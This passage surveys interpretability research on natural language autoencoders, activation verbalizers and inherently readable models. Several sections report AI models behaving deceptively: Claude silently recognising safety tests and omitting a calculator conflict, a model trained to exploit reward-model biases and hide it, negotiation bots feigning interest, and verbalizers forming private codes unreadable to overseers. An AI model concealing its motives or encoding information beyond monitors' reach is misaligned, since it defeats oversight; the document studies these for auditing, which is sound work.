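Nobody had asked the verbalizer about Russian. An Activation Oracle would have needed a question, and a question that mentioned Russian could have prompted a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained verbalizers to answer questions, rewording a question could change their scores by about 10%.

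In another case, researchers rigged a calculator that Claude had to use for a sum. The calculator returned 492 instead of the correct 491, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without mentioning it. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the results:

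| Setting | Responses with signs of recognising a test |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Ordinary conversations with users | Less than 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

Researchers can't check these figures against what the model represents, but the figures did move in the expected direction. Steering the model's activations towards the idea of being tested raised the figures, and steering away from it lowered them. Making the test questions more realistic either lowered the figures or left them about the same.

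The exact percentages mean little, because counting more tokens would raise them. In a test of whether Claude would use blackmail, the method found fewer signs of suspicion than Claude's written reasoning contained, probably because the 50 tokens usually didn't include the relevant passage. The verbalizer is also a copy of Claude and may recognise a benchmark's format by itself, as an oracle might work out that a user is Irish.

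### An audit of a model with a planted motive

The researchers' most demanding test was an auditing game. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this.

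An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the cause of the odd behaviour. To succeed, it had to establish that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate. Without access to the training data, agents that could use the descriptions succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without them succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

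In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and read in the descriptions that this was a known bias of reward models. The descriptions mainly helped the agents connect odd behaviours to one cause. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

Still, more than four in five attempts failed, and the set-up was favourable in two respects. First, the researchers read a layer where earlier work had located a relevant feature. At a later layer, descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the connection to reward models. Second, the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned from the invented documents. A description that mentioned the Oxford study could have come partly from what the verbalizer had learned. This may not matter to an auditor who only needs a lead, but it makes the result weaker evidence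 that the descriptions reflect what activations contain.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later returned to the models with secret words. It subtracts the original model's activations from the altered model's and describes the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the models. A harder task was to detect models whose training on a narrow kind of bad advice had made them misbehave more widely. On this task, the method did better than questioning the model but worse than the best existing methods.

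### High cost, worsening prose and false details

Natural language autoencoders take a lot of computation to train and use. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71 took 16 processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-weight model in about 90 processor-hours, on four somewhat newer processors. Each description from an autoencoder is about 500 tokens long, so producing one for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating 5 million tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose which parts of a long conversation to examine, and may miss the important ones.

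The writing also got steadily worse during training, because the reward doesn't depend on its quality. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm from the reward gave clearer descriptions at the same level of variance explained, but slowed training.

The most serious limitation the researchers report is that the verbalizer confabulates, making fluent claims that the source text does not support. Its description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a real chronicle that the passage had not mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

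The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. We might have expected it to fall as reconstruction improved, because deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the effect of deleting any single claim was too noisy to show reliably whether that claim was true.

The researchers could count these errors because they could compare the descriptions with the original text. No such text exists for checking a description of what the model was planning or suspected. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

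## Tests of whether descriptions of activations are true

A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be false. In July 2026, researchers trained a natural language autoencoder that started from deliberately false descriptions. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, although more than 99% of its claims about the text were wrong.

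Ordinary autoencoders do better than that, but at least three quarters of the checkable claims in descriptions from the released ones have no support in the text the model was reading. People can still learn the topic or tone of a passage from such descriptions. Nearly all of these measurements concern that text, so we don't know how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's reasoning.

### A false sentence can identify the right object

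When Anthropic announced natural language autoencoders, it wrote that it considers an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this tests only whether a description identifies the activation. They imagine a description that gives the words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

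The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the first part alone. Changing the second part to claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

Suppose a receiver has to pick a planet from the description "the second planet from the Sun, where clouds hide a warm ocean". Venus has no ocean, but the receiver picks it anyway because the first half of the description is enough. The description "the second planet from the Sun, with bright rings" is more likely to mislead the receiver, because the rings suggest Saturn. If the sender mentioned an ocean only for Venus, the receiver could learn to identify Venus from the ocean alone. A reconstruction score therefore penalises a false phrase only when it leads the receiver away from the target, and can reward one that helps the receiver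 find it.

A true description can identify something without explaining it. Šekrst and Geld point out that "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin".

They go too far in concluding that the score is completely insensitive to claims about what an activation does. They accept that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description altered the reconstruction enough to change Claude's behaviour. They reply that the new word picked out a different activation, and that only Claude's later behaviour showed what the activation did. That seems right, because the evidence in that experiment came from changing the model, and the reconstruction score would not have supplied it.

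### Starting from false descriptions

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start with false statements to see whether later training would correct them. They told Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write related nonsense. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

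They trained one autoencoder on these statements and another on ordinary summaries, both for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Measure | Ordinary summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained, after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims, before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims, after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction without making the false descriptions much truer. It also made the ordinary descriptions less accurate.

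The training did remove useless text. In another run, every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer dropped this sentence within 100 training steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up limited space without giving the reconstructor any information.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for why false descriptions worked so well. Claude usually quoted the last words of a passage correctly, even when told to make everything false, and those words may carry most of the useful information. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the passage in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and it covers only one small model and a fifth of the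 usual number of documents.

### Informative descriptions full of unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and accuracy separately. They gave a language model three different jobs as a judge:

- **Usefulness:** the judge sees only the description and answers questions about the text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense.
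- **Support:** the judge sees the text as well, splits the description into single claims, and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- **Writing:** the judge sees only the description and counts unclear, inconsistent or repetitive passages.

One text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Gellell, and then the name as Tracy Ellzell. A reader would learn that the text gives someone's real name, but not what the name is.

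The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models show the same combination:

| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

These were multiple-choice questions about broad properties, so a description could have every name wrong and still reveal the answer. To test for more specific information, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts for which the same question had different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book." The judge answered the question once with the correct text's description and once with the other text's description.

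The difference between the right and wrong descriptions grew during training, mostly because the wrong description became more misleading. The benefit of the right description over no description also grew, from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) For a question with two possible answers, a gain of 0.4 nats is like raising the probability of the right answer from 50% to about 75%.

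When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two had a correlation with the variance explained of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations can't show that better reconstruction causes more false claims, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be strongly correlated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no such rise for Claude models, but neither result suggests that training for reconstruction will eventually remove false claims.

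More training can also make descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how a model had solved a maths problem, even as the reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction replaced details an auditor would want.

### A true and useful word that earns nothing

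The reconstruction score can also ignore accurate information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The word "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But the reconstructor has to give a single vector of length 1, and its expected error stays the same:

| Description | Squared errors if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0) | Average |
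|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 4, 2, 2 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | 0, 4 | 2 |

No other guess does better. In general, the lowest possible error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that the description leaves possible. "Horizontal" leaves two opposite vectors, which average to zero, as all four do. The verbalizer therefore has no reason to include the word.

Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor must estimate the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to (0, 1). From this noisy copy alone, with the amount of noise in their example, the true activation has a probability of only about 51%. The word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1) and raises the probability to just over 95%, so using the word is now rewarded. Flow-NLA adds up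 the errors over many noise levels, because the description isn't needed when there is almost no noise, and the task is the same as the old one when there is nothing but noise.

| Model | Method | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
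| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made the descriptions more accurate without making them much less useful, mainly by preventing the usual decline in accuracy during training. Most claims were still unsupported. The example with four activations shows why the new reward should favour more informative descriptions, but not why it should favour true ones. A false word that reliably ruled out the vertical activations would receive the same reward as "horizontal". Lek and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee that the text supports the claims, and that other differences between the runs may have affected the results.

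### Changing one claim at a time

A high score for a whole description does not show which of its claims the reconstructor used. Using the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto had a language model replace a single claim in a description with a false alternative, then measured how far the reconstruction score fell. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

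Changing a specific claim lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims. With a threshold of 0.02 the share was 4.2%, and with 0.10 it was 1.6%. The edits had to change only the claim. When another language model made them, it often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made the reconstruction seem about seven times more dependent on single claims than it was.

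The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter. In one check, it detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to contain. Descriptions also repeat facts, so changing one mention may leave the others in place.

The overall meaning of the description seems to matter much more than its details. Paraphrasing lowered the score only to 0.75, while hiding the content words lowered it to 0.04. Many of the details were probably never in the activation in a readable form. Probes recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. If so, a verbalizer that names a person or a date has little information to base that detail on, and training does not teach it to leave such details out.

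### Private codes in invented stories

The changes show whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, not whether the claim is true. To compare the two, Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template. Each story names a character, a place and an object, then an activity and something the character finds. Dingeto recorded the activation after the object but before the activity, so it could not contain the activity or what the character finds.

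In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The description scored 0.94 with these claims:

| Description | Story | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. The word "paint" mattered most, although the activation could not contain information about the activity. The verbalizer was using that part of the sentence to encode other information.

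All five standard runs developed private codes of this kind. To check that these were conventions between the two modules, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. In the parts of the sentence that held codes, the new reconstructor depended on 8% to 23% of the claims, compared with 53% to 89% for the original. The new reconstructor could still use the true claims, so the gap wasn't just due to it being worse overall.

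This test can catch private codes that paraphrasing would miss. The stories use a small fixed vocabulary, which probably makes codes easier to form. But a verbalizer for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, had a similar problem. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words the verbalizer named, and only 6% were true. The large autoencoder for Qwen instead seems to fail mainly by adding details that the reconstruction does not need.

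### RECAP: changing the model instead of the verbalizer

Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction did not help. It raised its score by restructuring sentences, and the share of claims that mattered stayed the same. Dingeto therefore changed the model under study with a method called RECAP. Simple linear predictors read the model's activations during training and try to recover chosen content, such as whether each of 64 words has appeared recently. Their errors become part of the model's own loss:

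new loss = language-modelling loss + w × errors of the predictors

The model then learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. The correct answers come from the text, so they don't depend on the verbalizer or the reconstructor.

With the invented stories, new verbalizers described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. Using the stories raised the model's loss by only 0.001 nats.

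The results on Pythia-160M were more mixed. Given one passage that contained a chosen word and one that did not, new probes ranked the right one higher 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for the ordinary model. But only 44% to 46% of the words a new verbalizer named were true. That is far better than 6%, but some reliance on false words remained.

The model's loss rose more when it had to keep more words readable. For 64 words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, so the probability the model gave the correct next token was about 13% to 18% lower on average.

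Training with the predictors also has to continue. After 250 steps without them, a probe's accuracy at identifying one of the 64 words fell from 99% to 32%. Including the predictors in every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%.

RECAP also lets an auditor use a probe to check what the verbalizer claims about the chosen words. But someone has to choose those words in advance, and other words became no easier to read, so RECAP doesn't help find things that nobody thought to look for. It also shows only that a model stores the content. Replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model may have made little use of that content.

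### Whether a description adds anything to the text

An accurate description may still reveal nothing beyond the text the model was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two earlier kinds of verbalizer, the LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has had no special training.

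Researchers have tested verbalizers, which describe another model's activations in words, with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA decoder averaged 64% on these questions and Patchscopes averaged 38%. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 64% when it was given only the text and no activations. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the other model's internal state.

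Li and colleagues then trained models on facts about imaginary people, which a verbalizer could not already know. In one version, a person's attributes fitted what someone might guess from the name. In the second they shuffled the attributes, and in the third they invented both the names and the attributes. These are the results for a person's country:

| Version | LatentQA decoder | Text only |
|---|---|---|
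| Attributes fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled attributes | 3% | 2% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when it could guess the attributes from the name. After the attributes were shuffled, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. The activations at the layers it read may not have contained the learned facts, but in that case the decoder should not have answered confidently.

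In a final test, the verbalizer knew the invented facts but the model under study did not, so a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. The LatentQA decoder scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may have been guesses, but the invented values could only have come from the verbalizer.

Later methods do somewhat better. Activation Oracles, for example, recovered a small share of the facts in a similar test. Bazzani and Mossing also found a case in which natural language autoencoders helped. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text.

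This suggests that Qwen's activations contained information that the model could not output when prompted. But the verbalizer had extra training in describing texts, which may explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the descriptions for such questions.

### Are themes and repeated claims more reliable?

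Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes, and to trust claims more if they recur at several tokens. The evidence partly supports this advice. According to Zhang and Turner, the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes, 28% of its claims about named people or things, and 24% of its claims about details. Dingeto's results also suggest that the reconstruction depends mainly on the general meaning.

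Claims about themes are also less likely to be wrong because they are less specific. Bazzani and Mossing found this when they rewarded a verbalizer for true claims throughout training. For a text about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer named two wrong universities, while the retrained one mentioned a "likely university setting". The retrained verbalizer made fewer errors mainly because it was vaguer. Adding the reward only for the last 50 training steps also made the claims more accurate, but they lost much less detail.

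Checking which claims repeat across descriptions of neighbouring activations can filter out random errors but not consistent ones. The activations are often similar and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it could repeat a wrong guess based on its own knowledge. A private code would also recur, because the reconstructor relies on the verbalizer using it consistently.

### Claims about the model's reasoning

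The error rates above leave out most claims about the model's reasoning, because these usually cannot be checked against the text. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation, and Zhang and Turner told their judge to skip anything it could not determine.

The text can even be the wrong standard for judging a description. A judge would have found no support for the early mentions of Russian in Claude's English conversation, but those mentions led researchers to the faulty training data.

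Researchers can test some claims about a model's reasoning against its behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, then removed the mark to see whether it had influenced Qwen's answer. They could then compare the result with what the descriptions suggested. The descriptions stopped getting better at this task after the first 100 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing also cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how a change to the prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

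Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to confirm a description by other methods is least practical for hidden motives, where people most need it. They suggest treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that claims about reasoning are wrong at least as often as claims about the text.

They also propose a direct check that builds on Anthropic's experiments. A researcher edits the part of a description about what the activation does and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence for that part. If it does, the researcher adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the edited description implies.

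A successful check can still leave more than one interpretation open. Steering and more realistic prompts changed how often the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised a test. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same changes would have occurred if the activation represented artificial-looking prompts rather than recognition of a test. Distinguishing these interpretations would require cases where they predict different results, such as a real user's request that looks like a benchmark question.

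## Training systems so that their codes stay readable

Designers can train a system to be readable instead of trying to decipher its code afterwards. In one picture game, agents learned to use English words without losing any accuracy. But a language model with mostly zero weights, whose circuits are small enough to draw in full, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one.

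A system can also meet a readability target while its code stays hard to read. For example, networks that must base their answers on scores for named concepts can encode extra information in the exact values of those scores.

### Adding readability to the objective

Many of these methods have the same general form:

new loss = task loss + λ × readability loss

The readability loss falls as the code becomes easier to read, and λ sets how much this loss counts. Chaabouni and colleagues used this form to penalize message length, and RECAP used it to keep chosen words easy for a probe to detect.

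Let T be the task loss and R the readability loss. Suppose code A has the lowest possible T, and code B has the lowest possible total. B can't beat A on the task, and A can't beat B on the total, so

0 ≤ T(B) − T(A) ≤ λ × [R(A) − R(B)]

Training for readability can therefore raise the task loss, but by no more than λ times the improvement in R. It doesn't raise the loss if one of the best codes is already readable. In the game with 16 objects, for example, agents can use any of the 1,152 compositional codes and still earn the full reward. On a narrow channel, the loss can rise because bits used to help a person follow the message can't be used to inform the receiver.

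The inequality assumes that training finds the best code in both cases, but it often doesn't. A readability term might help by guiding the search, or it might hinder it, as when Chaabouni and colleagues set their length penalty too high and the agents never learned to communicate.

A bigger problem is that a computer has to calculate R, so R can only measure a stand-in for readability, such as resemblance to English. Bots trained to make their messages resemble English could write "I'd like the hats" to mean "I'll accept any offer" and still get a perfect score. Starting a verbalizer's training from English summaries has the same weakness, since its text can stay fluent without being true.

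### How Facebook kept its bots close to English

In the Facebook bargaining game, two bots see the same set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each bot has its own private values for the items, which add up to 10 and are set so that the bots can never both get the maximum. After talking, each bot separately states the deal, and if the two statements differ, both score zero.

Lewis and colleagues first trained a bot to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they trained it further using the reward. They did two things to prevent the drift from English that happened when both bots kept learning:

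1. Only one bot learned. Its partner stayed fixed as the imitation bot, which knew only the English in the human dialogues.
2. After every four updates from the reward, the learner made one update from the human dialogues.

The second measure works much like a readability term, except that the two objectives alternate. The table lists the bot's average score first and its opponent's second. The look-ahead bot also simulated how the conversation might continue before it chose each message.

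| Bot | Against the imitation bot | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training, kept close to English | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| The same, with look-ahead | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The bot's English stayed close to people's after reward training. Its perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of equally likely next words it chose between, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. But Lewis and colleagues give no scores for the pairs of bots whose language drifted from English, so we can't tell whether staying close to English lowered the bots' scores. Most of the gain from reward training disappeared when the bot negotiated with people, who often walked away if it was stubborn.

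Some of the English was also misleading, because imitating human dialogue kept the wording familiar without making the bots mean what a person would have meant. Bots sometimes opened with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bots had learned from the human dialogues that "Deal" usually comes just before the end, and so predicted that the offer following it would be accepted. Other bots feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could concede it later.

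In late July 2017, news stories claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. In the paper, which had come out in June, the researchers treated the drift as an ordinary training problem and solved it by holding one bot fixed. They wanted bots that could bargain with people, and went on to test them with people.

### Teaching agents the names of things

Agents that invent their own symbols can learn human meanings for them from a second task. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) used the two-photograph game described earlier, but spent half of the sender's training on labelling photographs with 100 English nouns. Both tasks shared a layer of the network and had 100 possible outputs, so each symbol had a matching noun.

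The agents still succeeded every time. The sender used 88 symbols, up from 38, and the symbols more closely matched broad categories such as "mammal" or "weapon". The share of objects that fitted their symbol's main category rose from 41% to 70%. Using more symbols is enough to raise this share, but the margin over chance also grew, from 23 to 37 percentage points. When the target belonged to one of the 100 labelled classes, the sender chose exactly the right noun 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

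The researchers then trained agents to play with a different set of photographs, few of which showed anything on the list of nouns. They showed people the sender's word and both pictures, and asked which picture the word fitted better. People chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. All ten people matched "dolphin" to the picture showing sea, and eight out of ten matched "fence" to the picture showing a patch of land.

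Making the code readable probably didn't hurt performance here because the game was so easy. Telling two pictures apart takes one bit, and some senders in the same study succeeded 99% of the time with only two symbols. A choice of 100 symbols left plenty of room for human meanings. We can't tell from this result how much labelling would hurt performance on a channel with no spare capacity.

A readability term can also reward messages for being informative, without using any human words. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) gives separate weights to three properties of a code. In outline, training maximises

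λ_U × utility + λ_I × informativeness − λ_C × complexity

Utility is success at the task. The other two terms come from the information bottleneck that Zaslavsky and colleagues used for colour words, with informativeness replacing accuracy. A larger λ_I encourages the sender to describe things that the current task doesn't require, which could help a person who wants the information for another purpose.

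That can be a serious drawback when few bits are available, as in Chauhan and Bera's small example. An informative code can also be unreadable, like the serial numbers that Kottur and colleagues' agents used.

### Concept bottlenecks and how they leak

Inside a single network, designers can force the answer to pass through concepts that people have named. A concept bottleneck model, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, has two parts. The first scores a list of concepts, such as "striped wings" and "red breast" for a photograph of a bird. The second predicts the species from those scores alone. When the parts train together,

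loss = errors in the species + λ × errors in the concepts

The scores can contain more than the concepts' names suggest. Suppose there are four equally common species and only one concept:

| Species | Striped wings? | Score for "striped wings" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 |
| B | Yes | 0.85 |
| C | No | 0.15 |
| D | No | 0.05 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But the exact score also identifies the species. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as

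I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the species, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is its score. Knowing only that a bird has striped wings leaves two equally likely species, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Training can favour this kind of leaking. Compared with giving 0.95 to every striped bird and 0.05 to every other, the scores in the table add about 0.06 nats to the average concept loss, but they can reduce the species loss by 0.69 nats. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 12. Even then, the network could score A at 0.95 and B at 0.94, and separate C and D in the same way, which would add only about a tenth as much to the concept loss. A heavier penalty might only shrink the score differences that reveal the species, without removing them.

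Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't directly harm performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes leakage so severe that models predict the target accurately from concepts that are uninformative or even empty.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests to detect leakage. If researchers shuffle the concepts so that they lose their meaning, accuracy should fall to chance. If researchers replace the predicted concepts with the correct ones, accuracy should stay the same or rise, and a drop means that the model was using something other than the concepts' meaning. An earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

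One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second part receives it, but in the bird example this would make A indistinguishable from B, and C from D, so accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem that a bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the list of concepts doesn't cover. Some designs give each concept a richer representation to recover the lost accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these tend to leak more. Leakage can therefore hide some of the accuracy lost by making a model readable.

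### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, the model divides its final activation into three parts before it predicts a token:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. The model also learns about three times as many unnamed concepts. The last step only multiplies and adds, so each concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. The loss includes weighted terms that make the named concepts match their labels, make the unnamed ones account for what is left, and discourage overlap between the two groups.

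After instruction training, concepts account for 89% of the model's output by Guide Labs' measure, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts, so people may not be able to read all of that 89%. Removing the remainder would raise the figure to 100% without explaining anything more. Guide Labs kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs fed the correct concept labels forward during part of training, then phased this out. None of its four readability measures directly tests for leakage. Guide Labs says its guarantee covers specific questions about an output, not every neuron or attention head. The layers that produce the final activation may be as hard to interpret as those of any other model.

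Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on a different set of tests and the other models scored 45.4%. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these gaps don't measure how much readability lowers scores.

Guide Labs has better evidence from smaller models that it trained on the same data with and without the concepts. It reports only a small, fixed difference in how the two kinds improve with more computing power. The smallest models are harder to compare, because the concept components made up as much as 89% of their weights. The most useful comparison would be with an ordinary 8-billion-weight model trained in the same way, but the paper doesn't include one.

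### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A network might also be easier to understand if each part connected to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

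The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The full circuit has only 12 parts and 9 connections.

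Another circuit detects whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model omit a closing bracket. This happened, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is much stronger support for an explanation than only fitting known examples.

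Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so tracing the circuit without already knowing its task would be hard. Some parts still had several functions. Gao and colleagues regard circuit size as only a proxy for how well people can understand a model.

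The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its ability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Work in 2026 has looked for cheaper kinds of sparsity and for more detailed explanations:

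- *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary models.
- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. It reports that moderately wider layers can make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity.
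- Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, built something like a sparse autoencoder into the model itself. Each MLP layer receives only a few features from a large fixed list, so it can't use information that the features leave out.

Mack and colleagues estimate that their design costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion weights. Changing the model's answers took fewer edits to its own features than to those of a separate autoencoder. Although the model has to use these features, descriptions of them scored lower in an automated test, at 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder.

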